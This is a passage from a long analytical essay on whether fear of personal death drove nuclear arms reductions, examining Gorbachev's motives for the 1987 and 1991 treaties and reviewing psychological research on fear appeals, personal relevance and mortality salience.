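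Ingram did not ask about fear for oneself either. When people explained their choices, they could rate the importance of punishing Russia, sparing foreign civilians, preventing a global famine or avoiding all-out nuclear war, but their own survival was not on the list. World BEYOND War's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support* describes two American survey experiments from 2018 that came slightly closer to testing this fear. In one, vivid information about what nuclear weapons do to a city and its people made respondents less likely to support using them. In the other, information about the risk of nuclear retaliation had the same effect. Retaliation would hit the respondents' own country, though not necessarily the respondents themselves.

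## 1985 to 1991: What produced the arms reductions

Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985, when the two superpowers were approaching a combined peak of about 60,000 nuclear warheads. Over the next six years he signed two treaties that started a long decline in both arsenals. He also spoke several times of nuclear winter, and years later he called it a stimulus to act. He is therefore the best candidate for a leader who disarmed in response to a warning of mass death, and the records of his time in office are good enough to test whether he did.

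### From a propaganda plan to two treaties

In the spring of 1985, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, told a few military experts to draft a plan for abolishing all nuclear weapons, which became Gorbachev's most ambitious proposal. According to the National Security Archive (2016), the drafters put the chance of American acceptance close to zero. They expected the plan to win propaganda points, and if the Americans did accept, the Soviet Union would still have its larger army. Gorbachev saw more in the plan than propaganda. He had met Reagan in Geneva in November 1985 and thought Reagan might really want a world without nuclear weapons. His spokesman and biographer, Andrey Grachev, wrote that by adopting the plan Gorbachev also "trapped" his own generals into supporting deep cuts.

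Gorbachev announced the plan on 15 January 1986. The superpowers would halve their strategic weapons and remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe, the other nuclear powers would join from 1990, and the last weapons would be eliminated by 2000. Reagan's adviser Paul Nitze remembered that Reagan first asked why they should wait until 2000. Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, called the idea a delusion. George Shultz recalled that Perle didn't even want the National Security Council to discuss it, in case Reagan ordered officials to carry it out. Reagan's formal reply in February addressed only the intermediate-range missiles.

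Reagan and Gorbachev came much closer to abolition at Reykjavik in October 1986. Gorbachev offered to halve the Soviet Union's intercontinental missiles, including the heavy ones that most worried Washington. The historian Vladislav Zubok recounts in Boston Review that Reagan then suggested eliminating all nuclear weapons by 1996, without consulting Shultz, the Pentagon or his allies. Gorbachev agreed, provided that the United States gave up testing parts of its missile defence in space. Reagan refused, and the summit collapsed.

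In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped demanding limits on missile defence as a condition of a deal on intermediate-range missiles, and in December he and Reagan signed the treaty. It obliged both countries to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who worked with Gorbachev's advisers, put the total at 2,611 in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (2013) and at about 2,700 in *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* (2026). Gorbachev also gave up the SS-23, which had flown only 450 kilometres in tests and so fell outside the agreed range.

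The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which Gorbachev signed with President George H. W. Bush in July 1991, covered far more weapons. In 1985 the United States had about 12,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 10,000. The treaty limited each to 6,000 by 2001, which on these figures meant taking about 10,000 out of service in total. It covered only deployed warheads, and the United States kept others in reserve. In autumn 1991 Bush began withdrawing most American short-range nuclear weapons, including more than 3,000 from NATO countries, because he worried about the security of Soviet weapons as the Soviet Union broke up. Gorbachev responded by removing nuclear weapons from the Soviet ground forces.

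### What Gorbachev said about nuclear winter

Gorbachev raised nuclear winter with the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, at Chequers on 16 December 1984, three months before he took power. According to the British record, 10 Downing Street's *Meeting with Mr Gorbachev* (1984), he showed her a full-page diagram from the *New York Times* comparing the three million tonnes of explosives used in the Second World War with the 15 billion tonnes the superpowers then had. He said a fraction of this would cause a nuclear winter. Thatcher wasn't sure the idea was relevant, given how much death and destruction would come first.

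A British official wrote this down at the time, so hindsight can't have shaped the record, which was released in 2014 according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's catalogue. But Gorbachev was trying to win over a Western leader, and his advisers had found the diagram for him. American intelligence analysts concluded that same month that Moscow was using nuclear winter mainly as propaganda. Gorbachev clearly knew the argument and thought it worth trying on Thatcher, but it is harder to say whether it had influenced him.

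Gorbachev made stronger statements in an August 1994 interview with the physicist Yuri Smirnov, who published them in a 1997 book. He said he had felt no great drama on receiving the nuclear "button" because he already knew how much destructive power the country had accumulated. One-thousandth of it was enough to destroy every living thing, he said, "And I knew the report on 'nuclear winter.'" He mentioned the report as something he already knew about and didn't say that it had changed his mind.

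He went further in Salon's *Mikhail Gorbachev explains what's rotten in Russia* (September 2000), saying that knowing a nuclear winter would devastate all life on Earth was "a great stimulus to us, to people of honor and morality". He was running an environmental organisation by then, and had been asked whether the environment now needed steps as daring as his disarmament. Smithsonian Magazine reports that he had already told Reagan in 1988 that Sagan was a major influence. If the transcript of that meeting confirms this, he was crediting scientists while still in office, though after he had signed the first treaty.

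Better evidence of his reasons comes from notes that his assistant Anatoly Chernyaev took at meetings of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. In the passages that Zubok and other historians quote from these notes and related Soviet records, Gorbachev talked about missile defence, the cost of another arms race and public opinion abroad. The historians chose those passages to suit their arguments, and he may have discussed nuclear winter at other meetings. Still, he gave these reasons to colleagues whose agreement he needed.

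Gorbachev came closest to Sagan's argument in a conversation with Richard Nixon, which Chernyaev described in a 1993 memoir. Gorbachev told Nixon that a weak country could explode all its weapons on its own territory, which would mean "suicide for it and a slow killing for the adversary". Like Sagan, he was talking about the suicide of a country.

### The drill and the reactor

Gorbachev also told Smirnov about a drill for a nuclear attack. He received a signal that missiles were flying towards the Soviet Union, and as minutes passed and information poured in, he had to order a strike in return. "I will not press the button even for training purposes," he said. Gorbachev was recounting this years later, and the story flatters him.

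If the story is true, it is still poor evidence that Gorbachev feared for his own life. The enemy's missiles were already in the air, so in a real war his refusal to fire back would have spared people in the other country without saving anyone in the Kremlin. His reaction seems closer to moral revulsion at the thought of killing millions of people.

His account of his colleagues supports this reading. He said the reformers he brought into nuclear policy already knew the casualty figures and the scientists' conclusions, but that personally signing the documents was "quite a different matter", and that some came to him in a state of shock. The danger had become personal for them because they might have to do the killing, whereas campaigners who tell leaders "this could happen to you" are appealing to fear for their own lives.

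Gorbachev made a similar moral argument in public on 16 February 1987, at an international forum in Moscow. According to the newspaper Tribune, he said that nuclear weapons meant the human race "has lost its immortality". He also denied that any country's leaders had a right to "pass a death sentence on humanity". He described leaders as imposing the sentence, although they would presumably have died too.

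Despite his revulsion, he did not give up deterrence. In October 1986 he told the Politburo that it was important to ensure "the inevitability of our retaliatory strike". He may have said this to reassure the generals, but Perimeter had entered service the year before, so duty officers in a bunker might have been able to retaliate even if he was dead.

The Chernobyl nuclear accident on 26 April 1986 gave Soviet leaders a more direct experience of radiation. Gorbachev told the Financial Times that the first experts to arrive were outstanding nuclear scientists, yet they spent the night in the nearby town, had dinner there and flew over the site without any precautions.

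Zubok writes that Chernobyl led Soviet leaders to see disarmament as a moral duty for the first time. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, later said that the accident "tore the blindfold from our eyes". The government had to mobilise troops and resettle people on a scale that reminded officials of the war against Germany, but nothing Zubok quotes suggests that they were worried about their own health. Chernobyl came three months after the abolition plan, so it can't have inspired the plan. It may well have made Gorbachev more impatient, because by August he was proposing the emergency summit that took place at Reykjavik.

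### What the scientists advised

Gorbachev could have learned about nuclear winter directly from two of his advisers, Yevgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, the director of the Space Research Institute. Both were leaders of a committee of Soviet scientists that had sponsored its own nuclear-winter calculations (von Hippel 2013), and Velikhov said he had briefed Soviet ministers on the theory. They probably discussed it with Gorbachev too.

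But von Hippel describes the advice on testing and missile defence in most detail. Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, and Velikhov arranged for American seismologists to verify the halt. According to *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019), Gorbachev suggested calling the project off after hardliners in the Politburo objected to letting foreigners in. Velikhov, by his own account, replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." Gorbachev kept up the halt until February 1987, although the Americans went on testing.

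In 1984, a group led by Sagdeev and the military theorist Andrei Kokoshin concluded that countering the American missile defence programme would be more effective and much cheaper than copying it. Soviet designers later estimated that they could counter it for a tenth of its cost. That advice helped produce the 1987 treaty by giving Gorbachev a reason to stop insisting on limits to missile defence. In a February 1987 memorandum, his adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to drop the demand. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, newly back from internal exile, argued the same month that the American programme would collapse on its own.

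Von Hippel was a participant and a friend of these advisers, so he may overrate their influence. But he can cite a transcript that the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, sent to Gorbachev. The KGB had recorded a conversation on 11 February 1987, when von Hippel and Jeremy Stone visited Sakharov's flat to discuss missile defence and deep cuts in weapons. Someone, presumably Gorbachev, underlined passages in the transcript, most of them facts about the balance of forces.

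### Money and American strength

In the weeks before Reykjavik, Gorbachev told Soviet leaders that the country faced "an arms race that is beyond our capabilities" and would lose it. He wanted to reform the economy, and the military was absorbing resources he needed. His statement is good evidence of his motives because he made it while preparing the decision. Economic pressure explains his wish to prevent another round of the arms race better than it explains his willingness to scrap missiles the country had already paid for. After the summit he promised not to cut defence spending, and Zubok dates the serious pressure on the budget to late 1988, a year after the first treaty. Zubok thinks Gorbachev's wish to remake Soviet society mattered much more than the budget did.

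Many Americans credit their own country's military build-up. "We said 'peace through strength,' and it worked," Bush declared in 1992. Soviet officials were divided on this. Many credited American missile defence (the Strategic Defense Initiative, or SDI), as the historian Melvyn Leffler acknowledges in *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018), though he doubts the claim. He also quotes Chernyaev, who thought American military power had perhaps played "no role whatsoever", and Gorbachev, who said in 1999, "We were not afraid of SDI." But Gorbachev had told the Politburo in March 1986, "Maybe we should just stop being afraid of the SDI!", which contradicts his later claim.

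The Pershing II missiles in West Germany are stronger evidence that the build-up helped produce the reductions. The Kremlin regarded them as the most threatening weapons it faced because they could reach their targets so quickly. In the summer of 1986, Soviet military experts proposed giving up the Soviet SS-20s in exchange for the Pershings' removal, and Gorbachev promised to support the experts against generals who objected. He would have had much less to gain from the treaty if the Americans had not deployed the missiles in 1983.

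A selfish motive would also fit best here. Some Soviet leaders would barely have had time to reach a shelter before a Pershing arrived, so a general secretary who cared only about his own survival would have wanted the missiles gone. When Gorbachev told Thatcher in 1984 that leaders now had only minutes to decide, he was arguing that short warning times could lead to an accidental war. Zubok describes the experts' concern as military. We have no direct evidence of personal fear, though it would help explain the treaty.

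### Protesters and allied governments

The historian Lawrence Wittner, also in Boston Review, argues that the movement against nuclear weapons pushed both governments towards the treaties. His best evidence from Moscow is a note of what Gorbachev told the Politburo in late February 1987, when he proposed a separate deal on intermediate-range missiles and described it as an answer to "the state of public opinion around the world". Gorbachev was plainly thinking about public opinion, but it's unclear whether he was giving in to it or trying to win it over. Von Hippel thinks the American campaign for a nuclear freeze also encouraged Gorbachev's circle by showing that arms makers and generals did not entirely control the US government.

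The movement's effect on the Reagan administration is easier to document. While researching *A Force to be Reckoned With* at the Reagan Library, Henry Maar found a memorandum of 16 April 1982 in which an aide, Red Cavaney, warned that the freeze campaign was "rapidly gaining momentum". The next day Reagan said on the radio that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and told protesters he was with them. Another aide advised adopting the language of a freeze to win over some of its supporters. Robert McFarlane later told Wittner that the White House had required officials to make at least four public appearances each against the freeze in thirty days.

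Protest also limited what Reagan could build and gave him a reason to negotiate. Congress paid for only 50 of the 200 MX missiles he wanted, and McFarlane said that winning even that money required "an arms control policy worthy of the name". West European governments, frightened of their own voters, pressed Washington to negotiate seriously. The zero option came partly from the demonstrators. Richard Burt, a senior official, told a European campaigner that "we got the idea from your banners" on the night Reagan announced the proposal.

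Much of this testimony comes from interviews and memoirs, but the officials had little reason to exaggerate the influence of people they had tried to defeat. Timing is a bigger problem for Wittner's argument. The freeze campaign peaked in 1982 and 1983, and Maar concludes that Reagan's missile-defence programme took away much of its momentum. Protest helps explain why the United States was offering zero by 1987, but it is a weaker explanation of why a Soviet leader finally accepted.

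### Trust, scandal and military advantage

Leffler thinks Reagan's main contribution was to reassure Gorbachev that he sincerely wanted peace. The evidence suggests this took time. After their first meeting in 1985, Gorbachev remarked privately that Reagan would make a good neighbour at a country house but was a dismal political partner. After Reykjavik he told the Politburo that Reagan "appears to be a liar". So trust can't explain the abolition plan or Gorbachev's offers at Reykjavik. It may have mattered more from 1987 on, though the treaty let each side inspect the other's sites, so neither had to rely on trust alone.

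Reagan, meanwhile, badly needed a success. In late 1986 Americans learned that his officials had secretly sold weapons to Iran and given some of the proceeds to the Contras, a Nicaraguan rebel force that Congress had forbidden them to fund. On 1 December he noted in his diary that 60% of the public didn't think he was telling the truth. Granieri argues that the scandal made Reagan keener to close a deal, and that Gorbachev's offer in February came at the right moment. This convincingly explains the timing but not the goal, which Reagan had announced in 1981 and held to in 1987, although Henry Kissinger and many conservatives begged him to abandon it. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5.

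American officials said START would promote "strategic stability", which normally means that neither side can gain much by striking first. The 2025 article *Negotiating Primacy* argues that they applied this idea selectively. They pressed for cuts in the heavy Soviet land-based missiles but left America's accurate submarine missiles relatively unrestricted. By American estimates, the Soviet Union had 75% of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles in 1980 and the United States only 24%, so limits on such missiles would constrain the Soviets more. The Americans also kept sea-launched cruise missiles out of the treaty, offering only an unverified promise to deploy no more than 880 nuclear ones.

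START was more than a trick, since the United States still agreed to halve its own strategic warheads. But fewer warheads do not automatically make everyone safer. If the remaining American missiles could destroy most Soviet ones on the ground, Soviet commanders would have had more reason to fire early in a crisis. Reagan could have sincerely hated nuclear weapons while his negotiators sought an advantage, and neither motive required him to fear for his own life.

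### Applying the four questions

By December 1984, Gorbachev had encountered the argument about nuclear winter, presented as a threat to all of humanity. If his later account is accurate, he felt personally responsible for nuclear weapons. The documents that historians quote do not show that he feared for his own life, though few politicians would have expressed such a fear to the Politburo.

We know little about Gorbachev's earlier beliefs, because he had nothing to do with nuclear policy until about 1980. The Politburo had accepted since the 1970s that nobody could win a nuclear war, so he did not need scientists to persuade him of that. Policy changed because he came to reject the older Soviet rule that the country must match its enemies weapon for weapon. He stopped counting British and French weapons, accepted foreign inspectors and gave up more missiles than the Americans did. The papers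 from 1986 and 1987 connect these decisions with economic reform, public opinion, the American Pershing missiles and advice on missile defence. A link to nuclear winter is plausible, but the evidence for it is mainly what he said afterwards.

Reagan had encountered the argument about personal mortality in several forms, but his diaries don't show that he was frightened for himself. He already wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, so neither *The Day After* nor nuclear winter can have given him that aim. The documents support linking the 1987 treaty to his long-standing dislike of the weapons, pressure from Congress and allied governments, and his need for a success.

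Fear of dying probably helped produce the treaties, but the best evidence of it comes from the public. Many Americans and West Europeans thought a nuclear war might kill them, and their leaders needed their votes.

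## 1953 to 2026: Experiments on fear appeals and personal relevance

Psychologists test frightening messages on ordinary people by giving one to some of them, chosen at random, and a milder message or none to the rest. Historians can't make this comparison for Reagan and *The Day After*. Psychologists have run a few hundred such experiments since 1953, most of them about health threats such as smoking, tooth decay and cancer. On average, frightening messages work a little, and they work better when people believe the recommended action would help. It is less clear whether making a danger personal helps campaigners.

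### From tooth decay to a theory of fear

Janis and Feshbach (1953), in *Effects of Fear-Arousing Communications*, divided 200 high-school students in Connecticut into a control group and three groups that each heard a different version of a 15-minute lecture on dental hygiene. All three versions gave the same facts and advice. The most frightening emphasized pain, disease and damage to the body, another described the same dangers less dramatically, and the mildest rarely mentioned them. A week later, the students who heard the mildest lecture were following its advice most closely, while those who heard the most frightening one showed no significant change.

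The frightened students rated their lecture as more interesting and better than the other students rated theirs, though they also complained more about its content. So an audience can find a message interesting and still not act on it. Janis and Feshbach suggested that when a message arouses strong fear and doesn't fully relieve it, people have a motive to ignore the threat or play it down.

Textbooks in the 1970s still cited this experiment as the main evidence that moderate fear persuades best, according to *Scared stiff* (1986), an article of advice for peace campaigners in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Later experiments mostly failed to confirm that finding. Chu (1966), in *Fear Arousal, Efficacy, and Imminency*, warned 1,204 schoolchildren about roundworms and counted how many wanted to take a drug against them. More children wanted the drug when the talk described greater harm,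 made the harm sound more likely, or presented the drug as more effective.

In 1975 the psychologist Ronald Rogers combined the same three ingredients into a general account called protection motivation theory. Psychologists now call them severity (how bad the harm would be), susceptibility (how likely it is to affect oneself) and response efficacy (the belief that the recommended action works). In 1983 Rogers added self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry out the action.

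*When information security depends on font size*, a study of computer warnings, describes the theory as two comparisons. People first weigh the threat against what they gain by carrying on as before. If the threat seems greater, they weigh their confidence in the remedy against its burdens. Both comparisons can easily lead a head of government to reject restraint, since a nuclear arsenal brings prestige and influence, and giving it up could be expensive or dangerous.

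### How the extended parallel process model works

Rogers's theory is better at explaining why people protect themselves than what frightened people do when they can't. The communication researcher Kim Witte tried to explain both in her 1992 extended parallel process model, which builds on Howard Leventhal's 1970 distinction between controlling a danger and controlling one's fear of it. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) explains how the model works.

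Someone who receives a warning begins with a threat appraisal, asking how bad the harm would be and whether it could happen to them. If the danger seems trivial or remote, they stop there and the message has no effect. In 1988 American officials urged 80 million households to test for radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground and can cause lung cancer. The test was cheap and simple, but few people responded, partly because they assumed that their own homes had less radon than average.

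If the danger seems serious and likely, the person becomes afraid and begins an efficacy appraisal, considering whether the recommended action would work and whether they could manage it. If the message doesn't include this information, they rely on past experience and prior beliefs.

People who think they can avert the danger then try to control it. Someone who is worried about skin cancer and trusts sunscreen will buy some. People who think they can't avert it control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, deciding that the risk is exaggerated or resenting whoever warned them. Witte argued that the two responses interfere with each other, because a man who is denying that he could catch AIDS won't ask his partner to use a condom.

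In this model, perceived threat determines how strongly people respond, and perceived efficacy determines whether they tackle the danger or their fear. Witte used the term "critical point" for the level of threat at which people give up on the danger. People who are very confident in the remedy never reach it, so stronger warnings make them more willing to act. People with no confidence reach it at once. For people in between, stronger warnings help until the threat reaches the critical point, then suddenly make things worse.

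Witte placed fallout from nuclear weapons among the dangers that combine high threat with low efficacy, so the model predicts a good deal of denial about nuclear war. Peace campaigners had already encountered this. Jane Wales, who directed Physicians for Social Responsibility, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that someone had interrupted a speech about what a bomb would do to the listeners' own town and said, "We know all that, but what can we do?" That was how she knew the time for such speeches had passed.

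A 1983 survey by Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw, which the same article describes, also fits the model. Compared with other people, antinuclear activists thought nuclear war was more likely, worried about it more, and were more convinced that people could prevent it. But campaigning may have given them that confidence, rather than the confidence leading them to campaign.

The model is easier to apply after the event than before it. There is no common scale for threat and efficacy, so a campaigner can't work out in advance where an audience's critical point lies. Witte's examples also show how hard it can be to tell the two responses apart. She classed angry protests by people living next to a nuclear reactor as a way of managing fear. But a resident who can't close a reactor alone might sensibly join a protest to close it, just as people who feared nuclear war in the 1980s joined a movement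 that helped push the Reagan administration into negotiating.

### What the experiments add up to

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 127 papers, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. It compared people who had received more frightening messages with people who had received milder ones or none, and averaged the effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The overall effect was d = 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35), meaning that the two groups' averages differed by a little under a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people ordinarily vary.

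Messages that also assured people about efficacy had twice the effect of messages that didn't (0.43 against 0.21). Messages that asked people to do something once, such as get vaccinated, also had twice the effect of those that asked for a lasting habit (coincidentally, again 0.43 against 0.21). Audiences with a larger share of women responded slightly more. In the 21 samples where researchers had tested at least three levels of fear, the most frightening messages did about as well as the moderately frightening ones.

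Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, even without any assurance about efficacy. When they recalculated the results of Chu's roundworm experiment, the most frightening talk had its largest advantage over the moderate one among the children who heard the least encouraging account of the drug. This result is particularly hard to reconcile with Witte's model, under which those children should have gone into denial.

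*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) had reached a less encouraging conclusion by applying a stricter standard. It included only experiments that measured behaviour and varied threat and efficacy independently, with a separate group for each combination of high and low. Six studies qualified. In these, a more threatening message changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and raising efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (d = 0.71).

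Witte's model predicts those results. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), by Witte and Mike Allen, had found a similar pattern in a broader set of studies, where strong fear combined with low efficacy produced the most defensiveness. Six studies are a small basis for a general rule, but they measured behaviour, which is an advantage because people often fail to do what they say they intend.

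Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, pooled 158 comparisons to find out which kind of assurance makes frightening messages more effective. The average effect on intentions and behaviour was 0.31. Telling people that the recommended action works made the messages more effective (0.35 with this information, 0.18 without it). Telling them that they were capable of the action had no detectable additional effect, though only one of the papers had tested that kind of assurance on its own.

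Four-fifths of the messages they examined concerned health. In the 11 comparisons about the environment and society, the average effect was only 0.06. Those topics are probably the closest in the collection to nuclear war, because one person can do little about them. Tannenbaum and colleagues had reported a larger effect, 0.24, for similar topics, but they counted attitudes as well as intentions and behaviour. Perhaps people agreed with the messages but did not act on them.

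These effects are easier to judge as numbers of people. Suppose the recommended action is a yes-or-no choice and 20 people in 100 would take it after a mild message or none. Tannenbaum and colleagues converted odds ratios into d by taking the logarithm and dividing by 1.81. Reversing that conversion shows that an effect of 0.29 multiplies the odds of acting by e^(1.81 × 0.29), or about 1.7. The number who act would rise from 20 to about 30 in 100, and about 70 would still not act.

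| Effect | Where it comes from | People in 100 who act, if 5 would have anyway | If 20 would have | If 50 would have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | Environment and society messages (Bigsby and Albarracín) | 6 | 22 | 53 |
| 0.21 | No assurance about efficacy (Tannenbaum and colleagues) | 7 | 27 | 59 |
| 0.29 | All messages (Tannenbaum and colleagues) | 8 | 30 | 63 |
| 0.43 | With assurance about efficacy (Tannenbaum and colleagues) | 10 | 35 | 69 |

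The three lower rows probably flatter fear appeals, because they treat changes in attitude and intention as though they were actions.

Results also vary between studies far more than chance would explain. Tannenbaum and colleagues reported a spread that implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.45 in the true effects. If those effects follow a bell curve, about a quarter of the messages did nothing or backfired. This is only a rough estimate, because Bigsby and Albarracín reported much less variation, but a positive average doesn't guarantee that any particular message will work.

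Gerjo Kok, Peters and others renewed their criticism in 2018 in an article whose title called faith in fear appeals a "false belief". Seven sets of commentators replied, and much of the argument was about the pictures of diseased bodies on cigarette packets. The two sides still disagree about whether a threatening message backfires on people who feel helpless or just has little effect. But they agree that its effect on these people is small at best, unless something else raises their confidence.

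This research reveals little about people who are already very frightened. Researchers can't ethically or practically terrify their volunteers, so most experiments start with people who are fairly calm. As the Bulletin put it, graphic images of house fires may persuade people to buy smoke alarms but are no use to someone in a burning house. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers could study more anxious people. *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* describes an experiment with about 370 people in which a more threatening article made the disease seem only slightly more threatening and did not make readers more willing to take precautions.

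Researchers often don't know whether fear caused the effects they measured. Only 71 of the 248 samples in the 2015 analysis included a measure of how afraid people felt. People in the other samples may have responded to disgust, anger or new information.

### Making the danger personal

Experimenters raise people's perceived susceptibility by telling them that a danger applies to them. One message about breast cancer said that one woman in 14 would develop the disease, and a more personal version added that the reader ran that risk too. This technique is the closest equivalent in fear-appeal research to telling a leader "this could happen to you".

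Tannenbaum and colleagues' results suggest that messages work better when they stress the reader's own risk. Messages that stressed only the severity of the harm had an average effect of 0.23, compared with 0.43 for those that stressed only the reader's risk. For behaviour alone, stressing severity had no clear effect, and stressing the reader's risk had an effect barely distinguishable from zero. But only 20 samples tested messages about the reader's risk alone, and the margins of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

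Self-relevance also affects how carefully people think about a message. Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and a colleague showed this in 1981 by telling American students about a proposal to require a comprehensive exam for graduation. Some heard that the exam might start the following year, and others that it would start in ten years. The researchers also varied the quality of the arguments, and attributed the proposal either to a commission of experts or to a high-school class. Students who might have to sit the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while the others paid more attention to who had made the proposal.

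So making a danger feel personal should help a campaigner who has good evidence and hurt one who doesn't. An official who saw nuclear winter as a threat to his own life, for example, would have had more reason to check the original model and notice that it left out the oceans.

People examine deadly threats less even-handedly than nuisances such as exams. In 1987 Ziva Kunda gave students an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Among women, heavy caffeine consumers found the article less convincing than light consumers did, but among men, consumption made no difference. The gap among women appeared only when the article described the danger as serious, so it is unlikely that the heavy consumers doubted it simply because they knew more about caffeine.

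In a 1992 experiment, Akiva Liberman and Shelly Chaiken had women read reports linking caffeine to a breast disease. Coffee drinkers read the alarming passages more critically than the reassuring ones, rather than skipping them, and ended up less convinced of the link than women who didn't drink coffee.

This defensive processing is discouraging for anyone hoping to frighten leaders into restraint, because the people with the most to lose were the hardest to persuade. Leaders also have past decisions to defend, which may add to their resistance. But the resistance can be reduced. David Sherman and colleagues found in 2000 that coffee drinkers accepted a similar warning more readily if they had first written about a value important to them.

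A personal-mortality argument can also be about the hearer's family. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported an early-1960s study of support for community fallout shelters, in which people were persuaded more by strong threats to their families than by threats to themselves. The Bulletin described the wider evidence as mixed.

Murray Hewgill and Gerald Miller (1965) also used fallout shelters as their topic, in an experiment that *The Use Of Fear Appeals* summarises. They played a recorded interview to 90 members of a parent-teacher association in Flint, Michigan. The more frightening version included 13 statements about the injury or death of the listener's spouse and children. It was more persuasive than the mild version if listeners thought the speaker was a professor of nuclear research, but not if they thought he was a schoolboy who had written a term paper. Hewgill and Miller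 didn't test threats to the listeners themselves. In 2015, Tannenbaum and colleagues still listed the comparison between threats to oneself and threats to close relatives as an open question.

In both shelter studies, fear for the family increased support for measures to survive a nuclear war. Neither study tested whether this fear would also increase support for a treaty.

### Reminders of death

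Some psychologists have studied the effects of reminding people of their own death without giving them any warning or advice. Such a reminder is usually called mortality salience. The research comes from terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s. They proposed that people manage their fear of death by holding on to their self-esteem and to the values of their culture. A reminder of death should therefore make people kinder to those who share their values and harsher towards those who don't.

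In a typical experiment, volunteers write a few sentences about their own death or about something unpleasant, such as dental pain. After a distraction, they judge a person or policy unrelated to what they wrote. In one of the first of these studies, published in 1989, 22 municipal judges in Arizona set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. Judges who had been thinking about their own deaths set an average of $455, and the others set an average of $50. This is an enormous difference for a sample of 22, and results from samples that small often fail to replicate.

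In 2006 Pyszczynski and others applied the method to political violence. Iranian students normally preferred a fellow student who opposed suicide attacks on the United States, but after a reminder of death they preferred one who supported them. In the United States, the reminder increased support for extreme military force that might kill thousands of civilians, but only among politically conservative students. If presidents reacted the same way, a briefing that made them think about dying might make them more willing to attack.

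The theory once seemed well supported. A 2010 review of 277 experiments found an average correlation of 0.35 between reminders of death and the predicted reactions, which is large for social psychology. Then Many Labs 4 repeated a well-known 1994 study in which reminders of death had made American students defend their country more strongly against a foreign critic. The final report, published in 2022, covered 17 laboratories and 1,550 participants and found no such effect. The laboratories that followed the original researchers' advice on how to run the study didn't find it either.

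Pyszczynski and two colleagues objected that some laboratories had recruited fewer people than the plan required, and said the effect appeared when they excluded those laboratories. Another team reanalysed the data under many different inclusion rules and found little support for the effect. In Norway, Bjørn Sætrevik and Hallgeir Sjåstad also failed to find it in two experiments published in 2022.

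Neither project repeated the 2006 study of military force, so the study's result could still be correct. But the study relies on a method that has failed in large, careful tests, and it would be rash to predict from it that frightened presidents will become more warlike.

Tannenbaum and colleagues found no reliable benefit or harm from mentioning death in a fear appeal, as the messages in 89 of their 248 samples did. When messages asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem, such as a suntan, the average effect was −0.11 if the message mentioned death and 0.48 if it didn't. This difference may be worth following up, since the theory predicts its direction and a leader proud of an arsenal might react similarly. But the difference comes from only 24 samples, and the margins of error overlap.

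### What does not carry over to a head of government

Participants in the 2015 analysis were 23 years old on average, and about two-thirds were women. Students responded more strongly (0.34) than general-population samples (0.14), though this difference could be due to chance. Almost none of the participants had government experience, and officials may weigh risks differently from the public. Even if they don't, it is hard to predict what one particular president will do from a message that changes ten people in a hundred.

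A smoker who quits lowers his own risk of lung cancer whatever other smokers do, but a leader can rarely remove a shared danger alone. When Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in 1985, the Americans went on testing. Restraint often depends on a rival, a parliament and the leader's own generals. This dependence weakens response efficacy, the one kind of assurance that Bigsby and Albarracín found to matter. But a head of government can do far more about nuclear war than any voter, so warnings that leave the public feeling helpless might still move a president.

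Signing a treaty should be easier to promote than a lasting habit because it is a single act. Complying with the treaty is more like a habit, since each new defence budget gives a government a reason to stop.

Experimenters choose the remedy in fear-appeal studies, and this is the most important difference from a leader's situation. A message about tetanus recommends vaccination, and nobody argues for anything else. A frightened leader hears from advisers who recommend a treaty, a missile shield, a bunker or more warheads. In Witte's model, any of these would count as controlling the danger if the leader expected it to work. The model therefore predicts that frightened leaders will do whatever they already believe makes them safer.

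### A minister hears about false alarms

Suppose a defence minister learns that her country's warning radars have twice mistaken satellites for missiles. Her officials put the chance of an accidental nuclear war at 1% a year. She lives with her children four streets from the ministry, which would be a target, so she can easily see that the danger is deadly and could reach her.

In one version of the briefing, her officials have nothing to suggest, because new radars would take 15 years to build and the rival country refuses to talk. Witte would expect her to manage her fear rather than the danger. She might ask how anyone can get a figure of 1% from two incidents, commission a second opinion and leave the subject off the next agenda. It would be hard to prove that she was in denial, because her question about the figure is a good one.

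In another version, her officials add that the rival has accepted a draft agreement to connect the two countries' warning centres by telephone, so that duty officers can check an alarm within two minutes. They explain why they expect the link to halve the risk. The agreement would cost little and needs only her signature. The danger is the same, but she can now take a single action that she has reason to think will work. If the averages for students also held for ministers, and 20 in 100 ministers would have signed after a dry memorandum, about 35 would sign after this briefing, though most still would not.

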